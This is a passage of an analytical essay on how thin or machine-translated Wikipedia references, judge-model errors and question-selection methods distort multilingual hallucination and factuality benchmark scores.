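A larger reference also gives the judge more to search. Wang and colleagues had 21 people answer multiple-choice questions about the dishes, using the English, French, Russian and Chinese articles. With Wikipedia's ordinary language links and Google Translate, they answered 73% correctly, although every answer was in one of the articles. With WikiGap's list of missing facts beside the English page, they answered 91% correctly. The questions came from that list, which explains part of the improvement.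 The 73% is more relevant to benchmarks, because people missed many facts in foreign-language articles even when they knew the answer was there.

### When machines write the reference

Lsjbot's articles come from databases, but newer automatic text comes from translation systems and language models, which make less predictable errors. Volunteers working on four African-language editions estimated that 40% to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations, according to MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (September 2025). The volunteers know these editions well, but nobody appears to have checked their estimates against a random sample.

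Good translation tools have only recently reached many of these languages. Wikimedia launched its own service, MinT, in July 2023. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Wikipedia at 24*, MinT supports more than 70 languages that the other services available to editors don't, including 27 that have no Wikipedia yet. Johnson and Lescak note that the English edition restricted its translation tool to a small group of editors, while many smaller editions made it widely available. A bad translation can therefore be easiest to publish in the editions with the fewest people to correct it.

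Some Wikipedia articles copied from another edition are left mostly untranslated. Tatariya and colleagues found that the Assamese article on Alexander Fleming was mostly a direct copy of the English one. It would count as long in a comparison of article lengths, but a reader who knows only Assamese couldn't understand most of it.

Editors sometimes respond by deleting the material. The same magazine article reports that Kenneth Wehr took over the Greenlandic edition in about 2021 and removed almost everything in it because he thought it otherwise had no chance of surviving. Evaluators who used copies from before and after the deletion would have had almost entirely different references. For the same model, the later copy would support fewer true claims and probably fewer false ones.

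AI translation has introduced errors into large editions too. 404 Media's *AI translations are adding hallucinations to Wikipedia articles* describes a spot-check of articles from OKA, an organisation that pays people to translate Wikipedia pages. An editor found swapped sources and new sentences with no source. The translated article on the 1879 French Senate election had extra paragraphs whose sources were about something else. In March 2026 the site reported that Wikipedia's editors had restricted several of the paid translators. The effect across Wikipedia still seems small. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* estimates the impact of language models on articles at about 1% in certain categories, although an average like this is weak evidence about editions with a few dozen editors.

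A correct machine translation from English adds true facts to a Wikipedia edition and so increases its coverage, but English sources already had those facts. A model that learned about the world mostly from English text will therefore gain more from the additions than one that learned from Bengali newspapers. The edition will still lack the facts about local people that were missing from English sources.

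An incorrect translation adds false statements to an article, and these do the most damage when the tested model makes the same mistakes. Suppose a language model invents a literary prize for the Bengali novelist, and someone pastes its text into her article. If the evaluators later test that model, or another one trained on similar data, it may mention the prize again. If it does, the judge will find the prize in the article and mark the claim as supported, even though the match between the two model outputs is no evidence that the prize exists.

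Suppose 80% of a model's claims are true, and the reference supports 60% of the true claims and 5% of the false ones. The support score is 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.49. If machine-written pages repeat so many of the model's errors that the reference supports 30% of the false claims, the score rises to 0.54, although the model is no more accurate.

Machine-written pages can therefore hide some of the drop that thin pages cause in a low-resource language's score. They also complicate the earlier split of a gap into model failure and reference failure. That split assumes an equal false support rate in both languages, which is hard to defend if half the articles in one edition are uncorrected machine translations and editors check most of the articles in the other.

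Using an older copy of Wikipedia only partly avoids machine-generated text. The English copy that Min and colleagues used dates from April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, so it should contain little chatbot text. But Tatariya and colleagues cite a 2019 report that translation tools left whole sections of articles mistranslated or untranslated, so even a copy from before ChatGPT can contain plenty of faulty machine translation.

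## What happens to the score when only the reference changes

If a thin reference lowers a model's score, checking the same answers against a fuller one should raise it. Three research groups tested this in 2024. Their models are long out of date, so the scores are mostly of historical interest. The size of the change in score still matters because, when the answers stay the same, the change can only come from the reference or the judge.

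### One Wikipedia page, then the whole internet

In the most direct test, native speakers working for Vu and colleagues checked biographies twice, as described earlier for Bengali. The full results also cover Spanish and Arabic, with 32 people per language.

| Biographies by | Language | One page | Internet | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Spanish | 88.4% | 97.3% | 8.9 |
| GPT-4 | Arabic | 81.9% | 90.5% | 8.6 |
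| GPT-4 | Bengali | 61.2% | 97.5% | 36.3 |
| Gemini Pro | Spanish | 75.3% | 82.9% | 7.6 |
| Gemini Pro | Arabic | 60.9% | 69.2% | 8.3 |
| Gemini Pro | Bengali | 57.8% | 82.0% | 24.2 |

GPT-4 scores 27.2 points lower in Bengali than in Spanish when the reference is one page, but 0.2 points higher when the reference is the internet. The same change shrinks Gemini Pro's gap between the two languages from 17.5 points to 0.9. But the gap between Spanish and Arabic hardly changes, going from 6.5 to 6.8 points for GPT-4 and from 14.4 to 13.7 for Gemini Pro.

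Coverage explains the difference. Let W be the score with the Wikipedia page, I the score with the internet, and A the share of claims on which the two rounds of checking agreed. The share of claims that passed both times is then

(W + I + A − 1) / 2

and dividing it by I gives coverage, if the internet verdicts are taken as the truth. For GPT-4 in Arabic, A is 0.897, so the share is (0.819 + 0.905 + 0.897 − 1) / 2 = 0.81, and coverage is 0.81/0.905, or about 0.90. Gemini Pro's figure is 0.87. Both are close to the 0.90 found for Spanish and far above the 0.62 and 0.69 found for Bengali. The Arabic pages were therefore about as useful as the Spanish ones, and a fuller reference had no gap in coverage to close.

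(Another table in the paper gives an agreement of 90.4% for GPT-4 in Bengali, with scores of 60.2% and 97.5%. That is impossible, since two scores 37.3 points apart must disagree on at least 37.3% of the claims. The calculations here use the table whose figures fit together.)

Adding the rest of the same language edition raises the score much less than adding the internet. In a larger set of 100 people per language, the native speakers checked claims against one page and then against the whole edition. GPT-4's score rose by 4.0 points in Spanish and 2.5 in Bengali, so the gap between the two languages grew slightly. If the Bengali page on a novelist omits where she taught, the other Bengali pages usually omit it too.

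Vu and colleagues found that English Wikipedia was a better reference than Bengali Wikipedia for every group of people they examined, including local figures. Even so, English Wikipedia agreed with the internet verdicts less often for Bengali local figures than for international ones. For Spanish and Arabic, the local edition was better for well-known local people, and the English edition was better for obscure international ones.

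The people differed between languages, so some of the Arabic gap may be due to a harder list. Thirty-two is also a small sample. In the larger set, GPT-4's one-page gap between Spanish and Bengali was only 10.9 points. If GPT-4's true precision was the same in both sets, the Bengali pages had a coverage of about 0.73 in the larger set, compared with 0.62 in the smaller one. The direction of the effect is convincing, but its size depends heavily on who is on the list.

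The scores also leave out biographies of the wrong person. GPT-4 wrote 29 of those out of 100 in Bengali and one in Spanish, where it declined to answer 27 times. A Bengali reader who gets a fluent biography of somebody else is badly misinformed, but the nearly equal scores of 97.3% and 97.5% cover only biographies of the right person.

The native speakers used English Wikipedia as one of their sources, so the internet score doesn't show what someone who reads only Bengali could confirm.

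### English pages against pages in the answer's own language

Chataigner and colleagues ran a much broader study without human checkers. They had six open models from the LLaMA, Qwen and Aya families write about each of 485 people, who all have Wikipedia pages in all 19 languages. The reference was each person's Wikipedia summary, and a small model, Mistral 7B, split up the answers and judged them.

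They compared three pairings of prompt and reference. In the first, an English prompt asks for a biography in, say, Tamil, and the judge compares an English translation of the answer with the English page. In the second, the prompt is in Tamil, but the answer is still translated and compared with the English page. In the third, the prompt is also in Tamil, but the judge compares the untranslated answer with the Tamil page. The averages over all six models are as follows.

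| Resource level | English prompt, English page | Own-language prompt, English page | Own-language prompt, own-language page |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 73.7% | 71.8% | 70.3% |
| High | 70.2% | 69.3% | 58.5% |
| Medium | 64.7% | 61.3% | 47.8% |
| Low | 56.9% | 47.6% | 44.4% |

The last two columns score the same answers against the English page and the own-language page. Switching to the own-language page lowers scores by 10.8 points in high-resource languages, 13.5 in medium-resource ones and only 3.2 in low-resource ones. The first two columns use the same reference but different prompts, and between them scores fall most in low-resource languages, by 9.3 points, because the models wrote less accurately when prompted in those languages.

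When judged against English pages, answers from the larger LLaMA model (70 billion parameters) score 66.7% in English, 68.6% in high-resource languages, 68.1% in medium-resource languages and 67.4% in low-resource languages, so there is no gap. When judged against pages in their own language, the same answers score 67.1%, 56.0%, 51.5% and 49.8%. Someone who saw only the second set of scores would report a 17-point drop from English to low-resource languages.

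This swap changes more than the reference, so thin pages may not account for all 17 points. Mistral reads everything in English when it has the English page, but with the Tamil page it has to split Tamil sentences into facts and compare them with Tamil passages, which a small model from 2024 does poorly. Chataigner and colleagues noticed that Mistral often translated the facts into English while splitting them, without being asked, and so ended up comparing English facts with a page in another language.

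The same answers in low-resource languages were split into an average of 34 facts when translated into English and 53 when left untranslated. English is a control because both set-ups use the same prompt language and the same page. The score still differed by 1.5 points, and the number of facts was 82 in one set-up and 103 in the other.

The small drop in low-resource languages also hides movements in opposite directions.

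| Model | Low-resource score, English page | Low-resource score, own-language page |
|---|---|---|
| Aya 35B | 28.3% | 38.0% |
| Aya 8B | 28.4% | 41.7% |
| Qwen 7B | 37.8% | 42.2% |
| LLaMA 8B | 54.3% | 46.0% |
| Qwen 72B | 57.4% | 48.7% |
| LLaMA 70B | 67.4% | 49.8% |

Three of the six models score higher against own-language pages, even though these are supposedly thinner than the English ones. Better coverage is an unlikely reason, because it should have helped the other three models too. The six scores also span only 12 points with own-language pages, compared with 39 with English pages. In high-resource languages, the spread is about 11 or 12 points with either reference.

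This is the pattern to expect when a judge can barely tell true claims from false ones. If thin pages lower coverage while the judge's errors raise the false support rate, weak models gain credit for false claims, strong models lose credit for true ones, and all the scores move towards the middle. The length penalty may also contribute. Aya 8B's low-resource answers averaged 19 facts when translated and 36 when not, so more of the translated ones probably fell below the threshold of ten.

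The own-language scores in low-resource languages therefore reflect both sparse reference pages and an inaccurate judge. For some models, one of these raises the score while the other lowers it.

### Translating the reference into English

The obvious fix is to translate the reference into English so that the judge can keep working in English. *Multi-FAct* (Shafayat, Kim and colleagues, 2024) took English biographies of 157 people from the original FActScore data, with the human verdicts on each claim, and replaced the English Wikipedia page with an English translation of the page from another edition. The answers, the judge and the judge's language stayed the same, so only the content of the reference changed, apart from mistakes in translation.

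With the English page, the automatic score was almost equal to the human one. The French, Spanish and German pages gave somewhat larger errors, and the Bengali, Korean, Chinese and Arabic pages gave clearly larger ones. The error decreased roughly linearly as page length increased. This relationship may partly reflect fame, since famous people tend to have longer pages, but a shorter page can also cause errors directly because it contains fewer of the facts.

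For a second test, Shafayat and colleagues sampled 10,000 people at random from each edition and kept the 100 with the longest pages among those who also had an English page. Even these pages were much shorter than their English counterparts.

| Language edition | Average words, translated into English | Average words on the English page | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 3,519 | 5,724 | 61% |
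| Chinese | 2,879 | 4,938 | 58% |
| French | 3,617 | 6,570 | 55% |
| Arabic | 2,829 | 5,648 | 50% |
| Spanish | 3,354 | 6,896 | 49% |
| Bengali | 2,772 | 5,830 | 48% |
| Korean | 1,521 | 5,144 | 30% |
| Swahili | 866 | 5,003 | 17% |

Bengali matches Spanish here, although its ordinary pages made much poorer references in the tests above. An evaluator who chooses only people with long Bengali pages can get a decent reference, but will end up with a list of politicians, religious figures, athletes and singers.

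Shafayat and colleagues also pooled the translated pages on each person from several editions into one reference. The pool of Asian-language editions still had an error of about 0.2, or 20 points, though this was lower than the error of any one of them alone. The pool of European editions and the pool of all editions except English both had errors close to zero.

That result is encouraging, but the test favours pools that resemble English Wikipedia, because the human verdicts it treats as correct were based on English Wikipedia. If a Korean page confirms a true claim that the English page omits, the test counts the confirmation as an error. It therefore can't show the main benefit of pooling, which is that other editions contain facts the English one lacks.

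That benefit can be large for some subjects. *Cross-lingual Biography Enrichment via Claim Extraction and Alignment* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the English and local-language Wikipedia pages of 300 women from French-, Chinese- and Azerbaijani-speaking contexts. The English pages averaged 31 claims and the local pages 89. If a model reproduced exactly the claims on the local page, the English page could support at most about 35% of them. The researchers chose women whose local pages looked richer, so this gap isn't typical of Wikipedia. Still, even the Azerbaijani pages averaged 94 claims, compared with 34 on the corresponding English pages.

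### The same English reference for nine languages

After testing the pipeline, Shafayat and colleagues used it to compare languages. GPT-4 wrote biographies in nine languages of the people who led each country in 2015. GPT-3.5 translated the biographies into English, and the judge checked them all against English Wikipedia.

Spanish scored highest at 0.633, followed by Swahili (0.619), English (0.615), Bengali (0.582) and Arabic (0.515). Chinese and Korean tied for last at 0.487. No Swahili or Bengali pages were used, so thin pages in those languages can't have affected the scores. The ranking no longer follows resource level. Swahili scored slightly higher than English despite having very little text online, while Chinese scored about 0.13 lower than English despite having a great deal.

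The Swahili result deserves some caution because GPT-4 gave more correct facts in English than in any other language, and a short biography that sticks to a leader's office and dates is easier to get right. The Chinese scores varied much more across leaders than the English ones, with a standard deviation of 0.230 against 0.086.

Translation accounts for part of the Chinese deficit. To measure its effect, Shafayat and colleagues translated biographies with known human scores into each language and ran them through the pipeline. The automatic score was 4.0 points too low for Chinese and 1.4 points too high for English. Equally accurate English and Chinese answers would therefore differ by 5.4 points, compared with the 12.8 points observed. The artificial gap between English and Korean is only 2.3 points. Replacing GPT-3.5 with Google Translate made Chinese scores 8.8 points too low, so changing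 the translator can shift scores by as much as many of the differences that benchmarks report.

Newer models narrowed these gaps quickly. On the same task, GPT-3.5 scored 0.57 in English, 0.18 in Korean and 0.12 in Bengali. GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored 0.58 in English, 0.52 in Korean and 0.58 in Bengali. The reference was the same throughout, so the improvement must come mainly from the models.

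### Errors that come from the judge

A true claim can fail even when the page supports it. The program that splits the answer into claims may garble one, the search may miss the right passage, or the judge may misread what the search returns. Vu and colleagues measured each of these steps.

| Measure | Spanish | Arabic | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting errors per sentence, GPT-3.5 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
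| Splitting errors per sentence, GPT-4 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Splitting errors per sentence, Gemma trained for the task | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Best passage among the five retrieved | 84.8% | 81.4% | 51.8% |

Some splitting errors, such as leaving two facts joined together, are harmless, but others change the score. In 175 Bengali sentences, GPT-3.5 produced 19 facts that weren't in the sentence, compared with none in Spanish. If such a fact is false, it counts as an error by the tested model, even though that model never wrote it. This problem is fixable. Once trained on examples, the small Gemma model made slightly fewer errors in Bengali than in the other two languages.

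Retrieval was much worse in Bengali. "Best passage" in the table means the passage that the original English search program ranked first for the same fact. The multilingual program missed it almost half the time. For Gemini Pro's Bengali biographies, translating everything into English before the search raised the judge's agreement with people from 71.9% to 79.5%. Searching in Bengali and translating afterwards gave 70.3%, so the benefit came from better searching rather than easier reading. But GPT-4's biographies showed no such improvement.

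With Gemini Pro as the judge and eight passages per claim, the automatic steps together passed 74% of GPT-4's true claims in Spanish, 78% in Arabic and 54% in Bengali. People reading the full page passed about 90%, 90% and 62%. In Spanish, the page omits about 10% of all true claims, and the automatic steps reject about another 16%. In Bengali, the page omits about 38%, and the automatic steps reject only about another 8%.

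The automatic judge made the gap smaller in this case. The difference between GPT-4's Spanish and Bengali biographies was 27.2 points when people judged them using one page, and 19.8 points when Gemini Pro judged them. A bad judge doesn't always make a low-resource language look worse, because it can also lower the score of the language with the good reference, where there are more supported claims to miss.

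Judges can also count a claim as supported when it isn't on the reference page. Vu and colleagues examined 180 cases, 60 per language, in which GPT-4, acting as the judge, disagreed with the native speakers. In 100 of them, GPT-4 had accepted a claim that was true but absent from the page: 29 in Spanish, 31 in Arabic and 40 in Bengali. GPT-4 was answering from memory, and it did so most often in Bengali, where the pages contained the least information.

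With the same Wikipedia pages as the reference, GPT-4 scored its own biographies at 91.7% in both Spanish and Bengali. Native speakers, who judged only by the page, scored them at 88.4% and 61.2%. Using a more knowledgeable judge removed the gap, even though the Bengali Wikipedia hadn't changed. GPT-4 also scored its Arabic biographies at 93.5%, above the Spanish ones, although the internet check had found the Arabic ones clearly less accurate. A model that writes a false claim is likely to accept the same claim when it judges.

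Newer, more capable judges presumably misread less, but they have also memorized more facts. It is therefore worth testing whether a judge follows an instruction to use only the supplied text, for instance by giving it true claims that the page omits and counting how many it accepts.

A similarly simple test can detect claims that wrongly fail. Chataigner and colleagues scored English Wikipedia against itself, which should give 100%, but the scores typically fell between 90% and 100%. Every fact in the text was also in the reference, so the missing points are all due to errors by Mistral, in its best language. Running the same test on the Tamil or Swahili pages would show how much of a low score comes from the pipeline rather than from the model being evaluated.

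*The Chronicles of RiDiC* reports nearly this check for Chinese. The facts and pages from the original FActScore data were both translated, which leaves coverage almost unchanged. The automatic score was 53.9%, compared with 61.7% from the human labels. The 7.8-point difference must come from translation and judging.

Classifiers trained to mark hallucinated words can also distort comparisons between languages. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* finds higher hallucination rates in Danish and Icelandic than in English and German, but warns that its classifier may raise more false alarms in the smaller languages. The benchmark also counts tokens, and models split Icelandic words into more tokens than English words, which gives the classifier more chances to mark something as wrong.

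Reference quality and judging ability also interact. Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, built good evidence for 190 claims in English, German, Greek and Romanian and then damaged it in four ways. Misleading edits cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy in English from 80.0% to 16.8%, and the losses grew as the language's resource level fell. Translating the Greek and Romanian claims into English recovered much but not all of the deficit. The same flaw in a page can therefore reduce accuracy more in a language the judge reads less well, so adding up separately measured reference and judge errors may understate their joint effect.

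### Giving the judge more evidence

Vu and colleagues tried three ways to improve the automatic score, all with Gemini Pro as the judge. The first supplied 20 passages instead of eight. Pages in these editions average 13 to 16 passages, so the judge often received the whole page. The second let the judge write its own Google queries for each claim. The third had GPT-4 write background text about the claim from memory and added it to the Wikipedia passages.

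The paper's error counts give coverage and the false support rate for each method. The figures below are for the biographies Gemini Pro generated, which contained more false claims than GPT-4's.

| Evidence | True claims that pass: Spanish / Arabic / Bengali | False claims that pass: Spanish / Arabic / Bengali |
|---|---|---|
| Eight passages | 73% / 75% / 53% | 18% / 15% / 3% |
| Twenty passages | 77% / 79% / 63% | 20% / 18% / 4% |
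| Google search | 89% / 88% / 88% | 45% / 37% / 19% |
| Passages and GPT-4's text | 88% / 84% / 71% | 33% / 18% / 7% |

With Google search as the reference, true claims passed at almost the same rate in all three languages, as they should with a fair reference. But Google search also let through far more false claims, and a false Spanish claim was more than twice as likely to pass as a false Bengali one. Perhaps the larger Spanish web contains more text that seems to support any given statement.

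This distorts both comparisons. According to the native speakers with internet access, Gemini Pro was 0.9 points less accurate in Bengali than in Spanish and 13.7 points less accurate in Arabic. With the search-based judge, the differences were 5.9 and 9.2 points, which overstates the Bengali gap by 5 points and understates the Arabic gap by 4.5 points, or about a third. Both errors are much smaller than the 19.5-point Bengali gap measured with eight Wikipedia passages, so search is still a large improvement. But an evaluator who adopts it should check a sample of false claims in each language, because equal coverage alone does not make the comparison fair.

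GPT-4's text worked well as a reference in Spanish but less well in Bengali, where the gap with Spanish was still 19.4 points, almost as wide as before. Like any machine-written reference, it can also repeat the errors of the model being tested.

The closest recent replication had a less encouraging result. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* scored GPT-5 and two small models on rivers, natural disasters and cars, with and without extra Wikipedia pages. The extra pages sometimes worked as intended. For example, GPT-5 wrote that a hurricane called Debby brought heavy rain to the Dominican Republic. The storm's own page didn't support this, but another page did.

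On average, however, the additional pages lowered GPT-5's scores, especially in Chinese.

| Subject | English, own page | English, search added | Chinese, own page | Chinese, search added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Disasters | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Cars | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.30 |

The answers were the same in both columns for each language. More evidence shouldn't remove support from a claim unless it contradicts the original page, so a halved score suggests a fault in the method. The judge received only the five top-ranked paragraphs, and in Chinese, irrelevant paragraphs apparently displaced useful ones. The search was also cruder than Vu and colleagues' because it looked up the subject's title once instead of searching for each claim. For rivers, the richer reference widened the gap between English and Chinese from 17 points to 36.

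Another approach is to ask only questions that the available pages can answer. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, tested 11 open models in 30 languages, using each language's own Wikipedia as the reference. They kept articles of at least 2,000 characters that had enough collaborative editing, and had GPT-4 write questions whose answers were in the text. In a manual check of 50 questions and five languages, the article contained the answer 98% of the time.

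They also corrected for the errors of the classifier that marked hallucinated words. If it marks H of the N words or word pieces in a language's answers, the estimated hallucination rate is

(P × H) / (R × N)

where P is the classifier's precision, the share of its marks that are right, and R is its recall, the share of real hallucinations it finds. After this correction, the rate had no correlation with the amount of text a language has online. Sindhi, with about 18,000 Wikipedia articles, had the lowest rate, at 5.8%, and Hebrew had the highest, at 16.8%.

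This fits the idea that thin pages produce much of the usual gap, but the correction has weaknesses. For 25 of the 30 languages, Obaid ul Islam and colleagues estimated P and R from errors that GPT-4 had deliberately inserted. In the five languages with human labels, the classifier did much worse on those labels than on GPT-4's. Precision also falls when hallucinations are rarer, even if the classifier catches the same share of them and wrongly flags the same share of correct text. A value of P measured on text full of inserted errors is therefore probably too high for ordinary answers, and by a different amount in each language.

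## Which subjects get an article, and how that shapes the questions

A question writer who works from Wikipedia can only ask about subjects that have an article. Editors use notability rules to decide which people, companies and other topics qualify for one. Each language edition sets its own rules, so benchmarks that draw questions from several editions may ask about different kinds of subjects in each language.

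### One bus company in three editions

In April 2024, English Wikipedia's general rule for notability was that reliable sources with no connection to a topic must have covered it in some depth. A book-length history of IBM covers the company in enough depth to count, but a newspaper's passing mention of Bill Clinton's school jazz band doesn't. Editors generally expect more than one source. Some groups also have their own rules, and Governance Across Borders' *Re-negotiating Rules of Governance* (2009) mentions criteria for academics, criminals, diplomats and entertainers.

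Some of the German edition's *Relevanzkriterien*, or relevance criteria, are numerical. A company, for example, has long qualified if it has at least 1,000 full-time employees or annual revenue above 100 million euros. According to Governance Across Borders, some arbitrariness is unavoidable in both systems, as it is in any attempt to sort the world into categories.

Consider an invented bus company in the Tanzanian port of Tanga, with 300 employees and a long article on its history in each of two national newspapers. It could reasonably qualify for an article in the English edition, where sources can be in any language and needn't be online, although under the guideline, companies may face stricter requirements. It has far fewer than the 1,000 employees that would qualify it for the German edition, so it would have to qualify there in some other way, such as by dominating its market. The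 Swahili edition has few editors, so the outcome there may depend mainly on whether one of them wants to write the article. Johnson and Lescak note that smaller editions can have more relaxed policies, and that their content can reflect the interests of a few early editors.

The German rule can be looser than the English one. A machine-tool maker near Stuttgart with 1,200 employees and almost no press coverage would pass the German threshold but could fail the English test. Some subjects therefore appear in only one edition because the rules differ, even if both have plenty of editors.

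Notability determines whether a subject gets its own page, and the English guideline explicitly doesn't apply to the content of articles. Editors often merge a topic that fails the test into a related article. If they moved the text about the bus company into an article on transport in Tanga, the edition would still contain the facts about it, but evaluators who looked for a page under the company's name would leave the company out.

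### Subjects that nobody has written about

A rule that requires published sources excludes people known mainly through speech. Everyone in a district may know a storyteller from her performances, but if nobody has published anything about her, improving her Wikipedia article cannot make her notable under that rule.

Local media are of limited help in meeting the English guideline. It accepts sources in any medium, so a radio documentary could count. However, it usually treats several pieces from one organisation as a single source, and it doesn't count press releases, public announcements or routine sports reports as significant coverage. If the storyteller's district has only one newspaper, twenty years of its coverage of her may count as one source. If somebody challenges the article about her, its defenders will have to find that coverage, which is hard when the only copies are on paper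 in the newspaper's office.

Johnson and Lescak point out that an edition's rules on reliable sources affect which topics can have articles and which points of view those articles can include. Where local sources are scarce, editors may have to rely on outsiders' work to describe a place.

A benchmark built on Wikipedia won't include questions about the storyteller, so it can't measure whether a model would describe her accurately or make up a biography. The model seems more likely to make one up, since models learn mostly from text and little has been written about her. If the same is true of many subjects that matter to speakers of a language, the benchmark omits many of the questions that models would answer worst. Missing articles can therefore raise a model's score in that language, even though thin articles lower it.

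### Four ways to choose the questions

Evaluators have chosen questions for multilingual tests in four main ways.

| Source of the questions | Same questions in every language? | What the score mainly measures |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects with a page in every edition | Yes | Knowledge of internationally famous subjects |
| English questions, translated | Yes | Ability to use facts from English sources in another language |
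| Questions written locally | No, unless someone translates them | Knowledge of subjects that matter to a language's speakers |
| A separate sample from each edition | No | Accuracy on whatever that edition covers |

All four can produce a number called a hallucination rate or a factuality score, but a gap between two languages means something different in each case.

### Asking the same questions in every language

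Chataigner and colleagues used 485 people who had Wikipedia pages in all 19 of the languages tested. Such a list can't include more people than the smallest edition covers. When the researchers compiled theirs, the Javanese edition had about 73,000 articles and the English one had 6.8 million. Adding a language can only shorten the list, and the people who remain are internationally famous. American was by far the most common citizenship among them, and English was the most common language.

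This tests every language on the same subjects but gives English an advantage, because many more of the questions are about local figures for English speakers than for speakers of Tamil or Swahili. The invented Bengali novelist would need a page in Javanese to be included.

Samples can become unequal again after the models have answered. Chataigner and colleagues discarded answers in the wrong language, and the models rarely answered in Javanese or Malay. The scores for those two languages therefore come from far fewer answers than the scores for Spanish, and those answers are probably not a random sample.

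Translation is the cheapest way to get parallel questions, or the same questions with the same correct answers in several languages. *Poly-FEVER* (Zhang, Anjum and colleagues, 2025) started with English claims that earlier researchers had labelled as supported or refuted. Most were based on Wikipedia, and the rest were on climate and biomedical science. Translating nearly 78,000 claims into ten more languages with Google's translation service cost $2,644, or about a third of a cent per translated claim. The model being tested labels each claim as true or false.

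This design avoids the problem of thin pages, because each claim comes with its answer and Zhang and colleagues dropped claims whose original evidence was insufficient. But English-language researchers chose the subjects of the claims, so a model that knows a lot about Bengali literature and little about American football gets little credit for that knowledge in the Bengali version. The test also measures only whether a model recognises false statements, and a model that does this well may still invent facts when it writes freely.

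The results depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. ChatGPT 3.5, now an old model, labelled 65.9% of the claims correctly in English and 45.5% in Arabic. Guessing would get about half right. With revised instructions but the same claims and answer key, English fell slightly to 64.1% and Arabic rose to 60.5%, so the gap shrank from 20 points to less than 4. The same revision lowered the Tamil score from 55.7% to 41.3%.

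Some of the other scores also suggest a formatting problem. The largest LLaMA-2 model scored 19.5% in Tamil, while guessing would score about 50%, so many of its answers were probably unusable.

### Questions written for each language

Benchmarks can use local questions to test each language on its own subjects. For *MultiLoKo*, Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) collected 500 questions for each of 31 languages. They took the 6,000 most-visited Wikipedia pages in each language from 2016 to 2021 and extracted a passage from each. Annotators rated each topic from 1 (local, such as a Swedish singer unknown outside Sweden) to 5 (global, such as YouTube). The researchers discarded everything above 3, and native speakers wrote short-answer questions about the rest. Two other people then answered each question, and the researchers dropped it if either thought the given answer was wrong or found the question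 ambiguous.

They also hired people to translate the English questions into the other 30 languages and all the local questions into English. This let them compare a model's score on, say, questions written for Hindi speakers with its score on English questions translated into Hindi.

Depending on the language, GPT-4o's two scores differed by up to 22 points in one direction and 14 in the other. The corresponding maximums were 21 and 15 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and 13 and 17 for Llama 3.1 405B. The paper defines the sign of this difference in two contradictory ways, so the sizes are more reliable than the directions. These differences are large for a test on which the best model averaged 34.4%.

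Averaging across all 30 languages hides the effect almost completely. The mean difference was under one point for each of these three models, because gains in some languages cancelled losses in others. The models ranked in the same order on both sets of questions, but the order of the languages by difficulty changed. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the correlation between the two language orderings was 0.54, where 1 would mean identical orderings. A developer could therefore use translated questions to pick the best model overall, but might then spend money improving the wrong language.

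Translating the local questions into English helps separate the effect of the subject from that of the language. Llama 3.1 405B scored 6.4 points higher on average when asked in the local language, and GPT-4o scored 3.1 points higher, although both are generally stronger in English. Bengali was an exception. Its questions ranked 26th easiest when asked in Bengali but 4th easiest when asked in English. Many of the facts were apparently stored in the models but harder to retrieve in Bengali.

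A model can get similar scores in two languages while answering different questions correctly in each. Of the questions that the most consistent models answered correctly in at least one of the two languages, they answered only 46% correctly in both.

Hupkes and Bogoychev also tested machine translation by running the English questions through Google Translate. All 11 models scored lower on average with the machine translations than with the human ones, by as much as 5.8 points, and the drop in individual languages sometimes exceeded 20 points. Poly-FEVER may have a similar problem because it also used a Google translation service, although poor translation may matter less for a true-or-false claim than for a question with one exact answer.

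Local questions also have weaknesses, including unequal difficulty across languages. Tagalog was the second-easiest language in MultiLoKo, ahead of many with far more text online, and Hupkes and Bogoychev suspect that its question writers made their questions easier. MultiLoKo's scoring program also required an exact match with a listed answer, after some cleanup. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only 4.8% in English because its answers were in a format the program couldn't read.

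Because the questions come from popular Wikipedia pages, they still leave out the storyteller. Ko, Chae and colleagues (2025) relaxed this restriction in *KoSimpleQA*. They asked Korean annotators to write 938 questions from their own knowledge of the culture and to record up to four reliable web sources for each answer. A subject therefore needs a reliable web source, but not a Wikipedia article. The topics include history, holidays and details of television variety shows.

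Model rankings on this test differed sharply from those on SimpleQA, the English test with the same format. Llama 3.1 70B fell from first to sixth, while HCX SEED-14B, a Korean model a fifth of its size, rose from eighth to first with 31.6% correct. Naver, which develops HCX, also helped to build this test. Rankings didn't change on MultiLoKo, but it averaged over many languages and compared general-purpose multilingual models, not models built for one country.

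Ko and colleagues then translated their questions into English. HCX SEED-14B's share of correct answers dropped from 31.6% to 8.5%, while its refusals rose from 6.1% to 44.9%. Refusals explain only part of the drop, because its accuracy on the questions it attempted also fell, from about 34% in Korean to 15% in English. Qwen 3 32B, by contrast, improved from 10.5% correct in Korean to 14.5% in English. Differences in subject can't explain these differences between languages, since the questions were otherwise the same.

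However, the 31.6% can't be compared directly with an English SimpleQA score, because the two sets of questions may not be equally hard. At least one of four strong models, including one from Naver, had to get each Korean question wrong. The English questions went through a similar filter that used four OpenAI models.

### A random sample from each edition

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues drew random articles from each of 30 Wikipedia editions and found no link between a language's hallucination rate and its resource level. Sindhi had the lowest rate and Hebrew the highest. If the result holds, much of the concern about low-resource languages is misplaced.

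The final set had 51,133 questions on 25,685 articles that had passed the filters for length and collaborative editing. Small models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, answered the questions. A detector built on Llama 3 8B then compared each answer with its article and marked the tokens it classified as hallucinated.

The detector makes mistakes, so the researchers corrected its counts with the formula given earlier. Suppose a model's answers in one language contain 10,000 tokens and the detector marks 1,000 of them. If its precision is 0.60, about 600 of the marks are right. If its recall is 0.75, those 600 are three quarters of all the hallucinated tokens, so the true number is about 800 and the rate is

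(0.60 × 1,000) / (0.75 × 10,000) = 8%

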